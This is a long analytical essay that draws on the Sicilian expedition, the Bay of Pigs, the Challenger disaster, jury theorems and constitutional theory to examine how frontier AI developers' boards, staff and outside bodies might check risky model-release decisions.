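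Five days later the citizens met again to arrange the fleet's equipment. Nicias, who had not wanted the command, asked whether the fleet should sail at all. He argued that Athens would leave enemies behind in Greece and make new ones in Sicily, that some of its own subjects were still in revolt, and that Sicily was too distant and too populous to govern even if Athens conquered it. Without naming Alcibiades, he also warned against a man too young for command who hoped the expedition would help pay for his racehorses, and he urged the older citizens not to let that man's supporters shame them into voting for war.

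According to Thucydides, Alcibiades wanted to thwart Nicias because they were political opponents and because Nicias had just attacked him. He also hoped that conquest would bring him money and fame. He told the assembly that the Sicilian cities were disunited mobs with fewer heavy infantry than they boasted, and that if Athens stopped ruling others it would risk having others rule it. After he spoke, the assembly was keener on the expedition than before.

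Nicias then tried to deter the assembly by describing how large the expedition would have to be. He said that the Sicilian cities were rich, well armed and strong in cavalry, and that Athens would need an overwhelming fleet, a large army, and its own grain and bakers. He reasoned that if the citizens still insisted on going, he would at least lead a safer force. They welcomed his advice and concluded that with so large a force nothing could go badly wrong. When someone demanded a figure, he reluctantly named at least 100 warships and 5,000 heavy infantry, and the assembly let the generals raise whatever they thought best. The few who still disliked the plan kept quiet for fear of looking unpatriotic. Thucydides counts 134 triremes, the standard warship, and 5,100 heavy infantry in the force that crossed to Sicily.

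This exchange helps explain why Athens more than doubled its commitment, but not why it went to Sicily, since the assembly had already voted for sixty ships. Middleton (2026), in *How Athens Lost the Peloponnesian War With the Sicilian Expedition*, points out that sixty ships was in line with earlier Athenian missions to the island, and that Nicias inadvertently turned a limited mission into a major one. He could object to the expedition but not stop it, and by presenting his objection as a list of requirements, he gave its supporters a way to satisfy him. A safety team that opposes a release by saying it would need twice the staff runs a similar risk, since the executives may hire the staff and release the model anyway.

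Thucydides was in exile in 415 BC and admitted that he wrote his speeches partly from what he thought each occasion called for, so the motives he gives Nicias and Alcibiades are his own inference. His account of how the force grew is more reliable than his explanation of why.

The Strategy Bridge's *Prospect Theory and the Problem of Strategy* (2017) describes the assembly's mistake as treating a larger force as a smaller risk. A larger force is less likely to be defeated, but Athens would lose more if it were. Suppose a fleet of 60 ships had a 50% chance of destruction, for an average loss of 30 ships. A fleet of 134 would need to cut that chance to about 22% to keep the average loss at 30. The larger fleet might still have been the better choice if it made victory much more likely, and in Thucydides's account many citizens looked forward to victory. The younger men longed to see foreign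 places, and the common people and soldiers expected wages and conquests that would go on paying them. But the older men also thought that so large a force would at worst avoid disaster, which ignored how much more Athens would lose if the force were destroyed.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory, which holds that people take too few risks when they expect a gain and too many when they expect a loss. *Thucydides as a Prospect Theorist* (2014) finds examples of both mistakes in Thucydides' history. The theory fits the vote of 415 BC only loosely, because Athens was strong and not facing a likely loss. It better fits the Athenians' decision the following year. Syracuse had been close to surrender when a Spartan officer arrived with a relief force, and the siege stalled. Nicias wrote home that Athens must either recall the expedition or reinforce it.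 A recall would have made the failure certain, and the assembly instead sent about 70 more ships and 5,000 more heavy infantry.

In 413 BC the Syracusans and their allies destroyed both forces. Middleton puts these at more than 200 ships and 40,000 men, around half of Athens's total strength. Thucydides writes that at least 7,000 men were taken prisoner and that few of the others got home. When the news reached Athens, the citizens, who had voted for the expedition themselves, were furious with the politicians who had promoted it.

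In an earlier book of the same history, however, Thucydides describes the expedition less as a misjudgement of the enemy than as a failure of management at home. Pericles, who led Athens until his death in 429 BC, had advised the citizens not to enlarge their empire during the war, and he had enough authority to oppose them when they grew overconfident. His successors were more equal in standing and competed for popular favour. Once the army had sailed, they pursued their own intrigues instead of supporting it properly.

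The treatment of Alcibiades is the clearest example. Just before the fleet left, vandals damaged sacred statues across Athens, and in the panic that followed, informers accused him of other acts of sacrilege. He asked for an immediate trial. His opponents feared that the army would take his side, so they arranged for him to sail first and face trial later. The city recalled him soon after he reached Sicily, and he escaped to Sparta.

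Scholars disagree about how well this diagnosis fits the rest of the history. The assembly sent Nicias a second force almost as large as the first, which seems inconsistent with neglect. Thucydides wrote the passage after the war ended, possibly many years after he wrote his account of the campaign. The two accounts support different lessons about faction, because in the debate rivalry helped to produce too large a commitment, whereas in the later diagnosis the commitment might have been sound and rivalry spoiled its execution.

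Modern historians also dispute whether Athens overreached. Drokalos (2022), in *The Sicilian Expedition Reconsidered*, argues that the expedition was a rational risk. Athens had been making alliances in Sicily and Italy since 458 BC and had sent 60 ships there during the 420s, so he sees the vote as the continuation of an old policy rather than a product of Alcibiades's ambition. He adds that the Athenians nearly took Syracuse, and that Sparta offered peace as late as 406 BC, two years before Athens lost the war. His evidence counts strongly against the idea that the Athenians acted on a whim, but less against overreach, because an old ambition can still rest on a bad estimate, and the assembly had believed a false report about the money.

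The Athenians' aims are also in doubt. Thucydides says they wanted to conquer all of Sicily from the start, but Middleton reports the historian Donald Kagan's view that the narrative does not support this. *Thucydides, Sicily, and the Defeat of Athens* (Rood, 2017) attributes much of the modern belief that the Sicilian campaign decided the war to the power of Thucydides's writing. A less gifted historian might have made it look like an ordinary campaign that went badly.

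### The Bay of Pigs and groupthink

In 1960 President Eisenhower approved a CIA plan to train Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. According to HSTalks, a publisher of academic lectures, he hoped it would solve the problems of both a new communist country 90 miles from Florida and a large group of exiles in the United States who were demanding action. John F. Kennedy inherited the plan in January 1961, and his advisers discussed it for about three months.

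The CIA first proposed a landing near the town of Trinidad, close to mountains where the exiles could hide and fight on as guerrillas if the invasion failed. Kennedy wanted to be able to deny American involvement and thought this plan too conspicuous. The planners moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, some 80 miles from the mountains across difficult country, much of it swamp. On the eve of the landing Kennedy also cancelled a second round of air strikes. About 1,400 exiles went ashore on 17 April 1961. Within three days Castro's forces had killed more than a hundred of them and captured most of the rest.

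"How could we have been so stupid?" President Kennedy asked after the Bay of Pigs. In *Groupthink*, the Yale psychologist Irving Janis rejected stupidity as the answer, since Kennedy's advisers included some of the ablest people in government, among them Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. Janis suspected that the fault lay in how they behaved as a group. He thought the same fault could explain why American commanders were unprepared at Pearl Harbor in 1941, why President Truman sent troops into North Korea in 1950, and why President Johnson kept escalating the war in Vietnam.

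Janis set out the full theory of groupthink in books published in 1972 and 1982. Its main condition is that members value belonging to the group. The danger is greater if the group is isolated from outside experts, the leader makes his preference known early, nobody insists on a set procedure for comparing options, and members are under stress and see little hope of a better plan than the leader's. Sacramento State's *Groupthink* lists the symptoms as self-censorship, shared stereotypes, the screening out of unwelcome information, and illusions that the group is invulnerable, unanimous and morally right. Janis also included pressure on anyone who disagrees.

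Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, opposed the landing in memos to the president but said little at the meetings, and he later reproached himself for saying so little. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, had taken him aside and told him not to press his objections because the president had made up his mind. The advisers still seem to have believed that the exiles could escape to the mountains, although a map would have shown how far the mountains were from the new landing site.

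Janis looked for common themes in decisions he already knew were poor, according to Western Oregon University's summary of his work. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research, notes that he based the theory on these fiascoes and that only a few studies of historical cases have tested it. The Bay of Pigs can illustrate groupthink, but it can't confirm the theory because Janis used it to develop the theory.

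He did examine two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The missile crisis is the better comparison because Kennedy relied on many of the same advisers as in the Bay of Pigs but had changed how they worked. He brought in outside experts, split the group into smaller teams and stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely. Beckner's *Decision-Making during Crisis* added Kennedy's Vietnam decisions to the comparison and found that the cases with more groupthink tended to have poorer decision processes. This is partly true by definition, since suppressing objections is both a symptom of groupthink and a mark of a poor process. The group also can't take all the credit for resolving the missile crisis, because Kennedy helped to end it with a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, which he kept from most of his advisers.

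In the 1990s, scholars reexamined the Bay of Pigs using declassified documents, interviews and memoirs that Janis had lacked. They found less evidence that a wish for harmony drove the decision, as Janis had argued, and more evidence that Kennedy was managing political risk. He had attacked the Eisenhower administration during the 1960 campaign for being soft on Castro. If he cancelled the plan, Republicans would say he had lost his nerve, and more than a thousand trained exiles would go home and complain about him. A smaller, quieter landing looked like a way to avoid both an open American invasion and an embarrassing retreat.

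Political calculation explains why the plan became militarily worse as the discussions went on, which groupthink does not. Moving the landing site and cutting the air strikes both made American involvement easier to deny. But a president who cared about his reputation also had good reason to find out whether the landing would work, because a public defeat would hurt him more than a cancellation. Political calculation alone therefore does not explain why he knew so little about the odds.

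The way information reached Kennedy may be part of that explanation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told him that the Trinidad plan had a "fair" chance of success, and the officer responsible for the word later said he had meant about three in ten. The CIA may also have had a reason to sound optimistic. Notes by Allen Dulles, the agency's director, which the historian Lucien Vandenbroucke analysed in a 1984 publication, suggest that Dulles expected Kennedy to send in American forces rather than let the exiles fail. If so, the CIA's leaders were acting as a faction, and the degree of harmony among the advisers might have made little difference.

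*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) offers another possibility, a "runaway norm", which is a shared standard of behaviour that keeps escalating. A group with such a norm can go too far even if its members compete with one another more than they seek agreement.

Experiments have given the least support to the part of the theory that Janis considered most important, the effect of group cohesion. In 1977 the psychologist Matie Flowers gave small teams a practical problem to solve and trained their leaders either to invite discussion or to push their own solution. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Teams of friends did no worse than teams of strangers. Carrie Leana reported in 1985 that members of cohesive groups held back their views less than members of other groups. These were short exercises in which nobody risked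 a career, so they provide little evidence about loyalty built up over years. They do suggest that a board worried about groupthink should look first at whether the chief executive states a preference before anyone else has spoken, and then at how friendly the executives are.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. Rubber is less springy in the cold, so the rings seal more slowly. The night before the launch, with temperatures forecast to fall well below freezing, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, asked NASA to wait.

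A presidential commission under William Rogers reconstructed the telephone conference that followed. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the joints colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who oversaw the boosters, challenged the evidence, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk privately. During the break, one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to approve the launch without polling the engineers. NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the dispute.

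The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, and against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. This became the standard account of the accident, in which engineers knew about the danger and managers under pressure to keep to a schedule overruled them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the launch as an example of organisational misconduct, but concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules and that the important mistakes had accumulated over years. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas damaged an O-ring, although the design did not allow for any damage. The engineers investigated, calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and classified the risk as acceptable. Similar damage on later flights fell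 within the range they had already accepted, and when worse damage appeared, they repeated the analysis and widened the range. In 1985 gas leaked past the main ring on a cold day, and on a later flight it damaged the backup ring as well, but NASA kept flying the shuttle.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers and managers who worked on the joint carried out their reviews in good faith and recorded the results, and each review became a precedent for the next. The process does not require anyone to hide evidence or knowingly gamble with lives. Vaughan thought two features of the organisation made it harder to interrupt. Everyone took tight budgets and schedules for granted, so working within them looked like ordinary competence. Information also lost detail as it moved up through NASA's reviews, so senior officials were told that the joint was an acceptable risk but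 not how much argument there had been about it.

On the last evening, Thiokol's engineers were warning NASA about a problem that their own company had repeatedly certified as safe to fly. Their evidence was also mixed. Gas had leaked severely on the flight at 53°F, but it had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Marshall's managers saw the recommendation as a sudden change of standards, made without the data that NASA normally expected.

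Vaughan explains the years before the launch better than the commission did, but her account is less convincing for the final hours. Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in a memo six months earlier that the joint could cause a loss of life. He testified that on the final evening NASA's managers, who normally required a contractor to show that a launch was safe, made the engineers prove that it was not. A habit of accepting O-ring damage helps to explain why the managers were sceptical of the engineers' warnings, but not why doubt should have counted in favour of launching.

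Thiokol also had a working check on the launch decision. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said that he was appalled by the recommendation to delay but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. If Thiokol's managers had stood by their recommendation, the shuttle would probably have stayed on the ground that morning. Instead, they gave in to pressure from their largest customer within about half an hour.

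The concept has held up in one later case. Insulating foam had struck the shuttle on many flights without causing a disaster, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a foam strike led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven. The investigators drew on Vaughan's theory, which she could not have fitted to that accident because she had published it seven years earlier. The groupthink explanation of Challenger is weaker. In 1989 the psychologists James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer found many symptoms of groupthink in the commission's report, but the 34 people on the telephone conference worked for two organisations at three sites and were hardly a close-knit group.

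Engineers who discover why a part wears out, and correctly predict how much it will wear next time, have good grounds for revising a safety limit, and doing so is not normalisation. At NASA, the damage kept exceeding what the engineers expected, and the agency increasingly relied on successful flights instead of an explanation. If an AI developer relaxes a safeguard after a model sets off a warning, it matters whether its staff have learned why the warning was mistaken, or only that nothing bad has happened yet.

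### What a case chosen for its failure can show

When NASA's managers considered whether cold was dangerous, the commission found, they compared only flights that had O-ring damage. This further error also affects research on failed decisions. The seven damaged flights had joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The pattern is clear when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights below 65°F (18°C) had suffered damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights for which NASA had data.

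A researcher who studies only disasters repeats the mistake of the Challenger managers, who looked only at flights with O-ring damage. Failures alone can't show whether organisations fail more often when people withhold objections. Suppose 100 organisations take a bold decision, 20 fail, and investigators find that people withheld objections in 16 of the failures. If people also withheld objections in 64 of the 80 successes, the failure rate was 20% whether they spoke up or not. If they did so in only 16 of the successes, the failure rate was 50% where people stayed silent and about 6% where they spoke up.

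This comparison leaves out bold decisions that succeeded. Drokalos gives the example of Scipio, who took a Roman army to Africa while Hannibal's army was still in Italy. The senior statesman Fabius Maximus opposed the plan, much as Nicias had opposed the voyage to Sicily, but Scipio won, and historians admire his daring. Similarly, in December 1968 NASA sent three astronauts around the Moon on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket, after only about four months of planning. Several engines had failed on the rocket's previous test. If the crew of Apollo 8 had died, investigators would have found a political deadline, fear of a Soviet rival and a recent warning that the rocket was unreliable.

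Failure also changes what people say about a decision. Witnesses have reasons to remember having doubts, and those who approved the plan have reasons to blame whoever proposed it, as the Athenians did. Historians may therefore find more dissent before disasters than before successes only because people talked more about the dissent after a disaster.

A single case can still show that something is possible. Challenger refutes the claim that an organisation is safe as long as its managers follow its procedures, and the debate at Athens shows that an opponent's demands can enlarge the plan he wants to stop. A detailed record of the order of events can also rule out explanations. For example, Alcibiades's speech cannot have caused the vote for sixty ships, because he gave it after the vote.

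Cases like these cannot show how often faction, overconfidence and weak checks occur, or how much they raise the chance of failure. Vaughan came closer than most to measuring this because she studied the earlier decisions about the booster joint as well as the final one. NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times before Challenger's final launch, and the same habit of accepting damage was present on many flights that landed safely. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a study of all its model releases, including the uneventful ones.

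## How decisions in a company differ from decisions in a democratic assembly

The Athenians who voted to invade Sicily decided in public after hearing the case against it, and many of them then sailed with the fleet. The leaders of a frontier AI developer decide in private, and most of the people affected neither work for the company nor own its shares. Lessons from an assembly may therefore not apply to a board. Still, political thinkers were studying how to restrain powerful people long before AI companies existed, and some scholars now want developers to apply what those thinkers learned.

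### Athens and a developer compared

| | Athenian assembly | Typical frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who votes | Adult male citizens, one vote each | Directors, one vote each; shareholders elect the directors |
| Who sets the agenda | A council of 500, drawn by lot each year | Usually the chair and the chief executive |
| Whether debate is public | Yes | No |
| How leaders lose office | Generals faced election every year, and the assembly could depose them sooner | By a vote of the board, unless a founder controls it |
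| Whether losers can stay in opposition | Yes, and in public | In the boardroom, but seldom in public |
| Who bears the cost of a mistake | The voters, who rowed and fought, and the cities Athens ruled | Shareholders, staff and possibly the general public |
| How fast voters can reverse a decision | At the next meeting | Within a day on paper, but contracts and releases may be impossible to undo |

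In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, a majority of the directors at a meeting with a quorum can normally commit the company. To act without a meeting, all the directors must consent. A single director can therefore force the others to meet and discuss a decision, but the majority can still disregard that director's objections.

Whoever sets the agenda can sometimes determine the result without persuading anybody. Suppose three directors must decide whether to release a model now, delay it or cancel it. Ana prefers release, then delay, then cancellation. Ben prefers delay, then cancellation, then release. Carla wants to cancel, but release is her second choice because she thinks a delay would give up the company's lead without making the model much safer. Two of the three prefer release to delay, two prefer delay to cancellation, and two prefer cancellation to release.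 A chair who wants to release can hold the vote between delay and cancellation first, so that delay wins and then loses to release. A chair who wants to cancel would start with release against delay. In Athens, council members served for a year, so no politician could control the agenda for long, but a chief executive may control a board's agenda for a decade.

The best-known reversal in the Athenian assembly came in 427 BC, after Athens had put down a revolt at Mytilene. Thucydides writes that the furious citizens voted to kill all the city's men and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. By the next day many of them regretted it, and Mytilene's envoys and their Athenian friends persuaded the authorities to hold a second vote. Cleon, who had proposed the massacre, spoke for it again. In Thucydides's version, Diodotus, who had opposed it the day before, defended the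 people who had reopened the case and argued that the massacre was against Athens's own interests. He narrowly won the show of hands, and a second ship set out about a day and a night behind the first. It arrived just in time to stop the massacre, although the Athenians still executed the men they held most responsible for the revolt.

Diodotus could win the second vote because he kept his place in the assembly after losing the first, and because the order took days to arrive. A director or executive who loses an important argument often resigns or is forced out. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot recall them. If it offers the model only through its own servers, it can withdraw the model but cannot undo any harm done in the meantime.

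Athenians could also challenge a decision in court. Under the *graphe paranomon*, the prosecution of unlawful proposals, any citizen could swear that a decree broke the law, which suspended the decree until a large jury had heard the case. If the jury agreed, it annulled the decree and usually fined the proposer, who lost the right to make proposals after three convictions. A prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the votes also had to pay a fine.

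The Athenian procedure for prosecuting unlawful proposals worked only as long as the assembly respected it. In 406 BC the assembly considered a proposal to judge eight generals with a single vote for failing to rescue sailors after winning a sea battle. Some citizens tried to prosecute the proposal as unlawful, but withdrew when the crowd threatened to judge them along with the generals. The assembly condemned all eight, executed the six who were in Athens, and later regretted it. In 411 BC, the organisers of a coup persuaded the assembly to suspend the procedure before they asked it to give up the democracy.

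The nearest equivalent in an American company is a shareholder lawsuit, which usually comes after the decision and is hard to win because of the business judgment rule. In 1985, however, the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, grossly negligent for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting. They had relied on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive and had not read the agreement. The next year Delaware allowed companies to excuse their directors from paying damages for such carelessness, and most large companies have since done so. A director who gives careless advice therefore risks much less than an Athenian did.

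In Thucydides's version of the Mytilene debate, Diodotus complains that Athenian citizens punish their advisers for bad policies but never themselves, and says they would judge more calmly if advisers and voters suffered equally. Still, the citizens had to fight in the wars they voted for. If a developer's model helps somebody cause a disaster, most of the victims will have had no say in its release, just as the people of Mytilene had no say in the Athenian vote.

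### When a majority is likely to be right

Many people deciding together may also be more accurate than one person. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument in 1785. Suppose three people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each is right 60% of the time. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. For any odd number *n* of voters who are each right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every *k* larger than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick the *k* voters who are right.

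If each voter is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%. A larger group is more likely to choose the answer its members lean towards, so adding voters improves decisions only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

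The theorem depends on several assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) examines. There must be a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. In the simplest version, each voter has the same better-than-even chance of finding it and votes for the answer he or she believes is correct. The votes must also be independent, so that learning that one voter is wrong does not change the odds that another is.

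A board's decisions fit these conditions poorly. The question of whether a model will help an amateur make a pathogen has a correct answer, but the question of how much risk to accept may not. Directors also differ in skill. One expert who is right 80% of the time does better alone than a majority vote of 11 independent directors who are each right 60% of the time, and it would take 17 of them to match her. If she joins two of them on a committee that decides by majority, the committee is right only about 74% of the time.

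Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Secret ballots do not guarantee it, because people who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake for the same reason. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that Condorcet's version requires the truth to be the latest common cause of the votes. In most courtrooms and many expert panels, the members also share one body of evidence, which influences all their votes.

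Suppose all the directors read the same briefing, which supports the right decision three times out of four and is misleading otherwise. Each director is right 70% of the time when the briefing supports the right decision and 30% of the time when it is misleading, which makes a single director right 60% of the time overall. A very large board would follow the briefing and be right 75% of the time, and adding more members would not raise that figure.

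Rhetoric and hierarchy can do more damage. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes a standard way to model them, in which other voters sometimes copy an opinion leader. Suppose the chief executive speaks first and is right 60% of the time. Each of the others copies him half the time and otherwise forms an independent view, which is also right 60% of the time.

| How members reach their views | One member | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
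| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| From one shared briefing | 60% | 71% | 75% |
| By copying the first speaker half the time | 60% | 62% | 60% |

The group of 101 in the last row does slightly worse than the group of 11 because a small group will sometimes outvote a mistaken leader by luck, and a large one almost never will. A speaker could sway Athenian citizens but did not control their pay, whereas executives whose pay and promotion depend on the first speaker may copy him more than half the time.

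Discussion is still often worthwhile because it lets people correct one another. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, earlier studies disagreed about whether exchanging opinions made groups more or less accurate. Suppose discussion in a group of 11 raises the accuracy of each member's judgement from 60% to 70%, but each of the other ten members copies the first speaker half the time. The majority is then right about 73% of the time, slightly less than if they had voted at 60% without talking. Writing down their views before talking might preserve some of the benefits of both independent judgement and discussion.

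Disagreement between factions can improve a group's decisions. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), the political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can become more accurate when different groups tend to err in opposite directions, even if some voters are poorly informed. A board with one director who usually underrates the danger of a release and another who usually overrates it may do better than a board whose directors agree more often.

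### Madison's remedy for faction

Condorcet's voters all want the right answer, but James Madison, who helped draft the United States Constitution, expected that many voters would want something else. In Federalist No. 10 (1787), a newspaper essay defending the proposed constitution, he defined a faction as a minority or majority whose shared passion or interest works against the rights of others or the good of the whole community. Safety researchers who press together for a delay would be a faction in his sense only if the delay harmed the rights of others or the good of the whole community.

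Madison thought that a government could prevent factions only by abolishing liberty or by giving everyone the same opinions and interests. He considered the first worse than faction itself and the second impossible, so he looked for ways to limit the damage. A minority faction would normally lose the vote, but a small democracy had no protection against a majority faction. A large republic, he argued, would contain so many different interests that a majority would seldom unite behind a harmful plan.

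An AI company is more like Madison's small democracy. It hires people who believe in the technology and pays many of them partly in shares, so if a release would raise the share price, the engineer, the head of sales and the finance director all gain from it. Hiring another thousand people on the same terms makes the company larger but does not add the variety of interests that Madison relied on.

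Madison added in Federalist No. 51 (1788) that the members of each branch need both the power to resist the other branches and a personal motive to do so. They should also have as little say as possible in choosing the other branches' members or setting their pay. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to resist, but the overlap between OpenAI's two boards is close to what Madison advised against. Anthropic's trustees are closer to his model, although the founders help choose candidates for the company's board.

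Madison considered elections the main control on a government and these internal checks a supplement. The public cannot vote out a developer's directors, and the closest thing to an electorate inside the company is its staff.

### Whether staff act as an electorate

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation people depend on gets worse, they can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. He had noticed that Nigeria's railway service stayed poor despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain.

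The same can happen at an AI developer. Suppose 30 of its 100 researchers think its safety tests are too weak. If 20 of the 30 resign, the share of critics falls from 30% to 12.5% (10 of 80). If the 20 join a competitor, they may improve its tests, but they will probably also help it build models faster.

The possibility of exit can make voice more effective, because leaders have reason to listen to valuable people who might leave. Hirschman thought loyalty mattered because it kept people in the organisation long enough to threaten to leave. Frontier developers compete fiercely for researchers, so their staff can make this threat more credibly than most employees. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in a letter in November 2023. In 2026, staff there pressed the company over political donations.

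Unlike votes, that leverage is not shared equally. A researcher whom every competitor wants to hire has much more of it than an office manager, although both would suffer equally from an accident. Staff who sign an open letter can also see who has already signed, and their managers can see who has not, so the six-hundredth signature is weaker evidence of the signer's own judgement than a secret ballot would be.

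Equity also gives staff a different interest from the public's. Suppose an employee holds shares worth $4 million and expects a six-month delay to reduce their value by 5%. The delay would cost her $200,000, while almost all the benefit of avoiding an accident would go to other people. The shares give her a reason to fear a disaster that would ruin the company, but less reason to worry about harm the company will never have to pay for. The Athenian rowers who expected wages from the Sicilian expedition had a similar interest in voting for it.

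Staff are therefore more like an interest group with unusual bargaining power than an electorate. They may well use that power to stop a reckless decision. But they are most likely to act together when a decision threatens something they all value, so they could equally oppose a careful director who wants to stop a release or remove the chief executive.

The distinction is less clear at Anthropic because employees who own voting shares vote as shareholders. If Mowshowitz reads the company's filing correctly, their support could let the founders overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees with more shares would have more votes, so those with the most influence would also have the most money at stake.

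### Hall's argument about enlightened absolutists

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) that developers should accept constitutional limits on themselves. He was responding to what Anthropic calls a constitution, a long document that describes how its model Claude should behave. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Hall admires the document's values but objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at will. He compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose enlightened opinions did not bind his successors.

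Hall wants power to be divided, as the Greek historian Polybius thought it was among Rome's consuls, senate and popular assemblies. He also wants the limits on power to be self-enforcing, so that powerful people lose more by breaking them than by keeping them. His example, from the work of Douglass North and Barry Weingast, is England after the revolution of 1688. Earlier kings had often broken the terms of their loans, so lenders were wary and credit was expensive. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's agreement to change taxes or loan terms. Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king who ignored it, which gave the Crown good reason to keep its promises.

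As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven people with a contractual right to see safety evaluations and internal deliberations. Its job would be to prevent an AI-enabled dictatorship, whether by the company, a government or the AI itself. The board could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review, and so could employees if enough of them signed a petition. He made the same criticism of Anthropic's document in an interview for Gilson's *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (2026) and called for a separation of powers for AI.

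Hall's criticism is a little unfair to the document, which Anthropic wrote to train a model, not to govern a company. He discusses the Trust only briefly, and it had not yet gained its majority on the board when he wrote. Even so, the Trust cannot itself delay a release, as the board he proposes could.

Hall's proposal does not fully pass his own test. Parliament could make the Crown keep its word because it controlled money that the Crown needed. A developer would need nothing from Hall's board except its good opinion. If the company ignored a 90-day delay, someone would have to go to court, and a judge would have to act before the release. The limit would be closer to self-enforcing if a cloud provider or insurer had agreed in advance to withdraw its services, but those firms may also profit from an early release.

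The most obvious objection is speed, since a 90-day delay could erase a developer's lead over a rival three months behind. Hall replies that a company could accept outside review on condition that its rivals do the same, and that researchers may prefer to work for a company with credible limits. The first reply is stronger because a joint commitment removes the disadvantage, though it also lets the least willing company block everybody else.

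Hall cites Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, as an example of enforcement by contract. Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, consider the board largely a failure. It decided fewer than 250 cases in five years. They blame its part-time members, internal struggles for control and a position outside the company that left Meta free to reject its recommendations. They prefer five to seven full-time judges inside each developer, partly because outsiders lack the technical knowledge to understand a model's behaviour. Hall concedes that no outside body yet has the competence to evaluate frontier models.

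But the court that Darmon and Reed propose would interpret the rules for a model's behaviour, perhaps in hundreds of cases. A board that considers only a few major releases a year would have much less work, so the Oversight Board's slowness is less of a concern. The Oversight Board's weakness is a bigger concern, because if Meta could reject its recommendations about social media posts, a developer could more easily reject advice to postpone its most valuable product. Expert staff could also work for an outside board rather than for the developer. As the developer's employees, they would know more about the model but be more likely to share the mistakes and interests of the people they were judging.

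A developer also shouldn't publicly discuss some of what it knows, including ways to misuse its models and weaknesses in its security. Athens debated its expedition to Sicily openly, and news of the fleet reached Syracuse well before the ships did. The need for secrecy is a good argument against public debate, but not against a small outside board whose members could see confidential material and promise not to reveal it.

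Other critics would leave the job to governments. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, argues that even an excellent company document has no democratic authority. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. The document about Claude's behaviour played no part, because it did not cover the military models. Abiri concludes that legislatures and treaties should settle such questions, so that they do not depend on one chief executive's courage. Hall's outside board would not have settled the dispute, because it could restrain Anthropic but not the government.

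Regulation and internal checks complement each other. A regulator can set a minimum standard for every company, which no single board can do. But a regulator usually knows less about a particular model than the company's board does, and may act only after the release. Hall also fears that a company with powerful enough AI could outwit its regulators, and so wants the limits in place beforehand.

Asking the public for its opinion is a weaker substitute. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for an AI model. About half of their suggestions overlapped with Anthropic's principles, and a model trained on the public version showed less bias and performed equally well on language and reasoning tests. Abiri criticizes Anthropic for making no use of the experiment in its 2026 document. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate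 is weirdly narrow* objects more broadly that such panels supply information but decide nothing, and that developers do not ask them who should approve a release or receive the profits.

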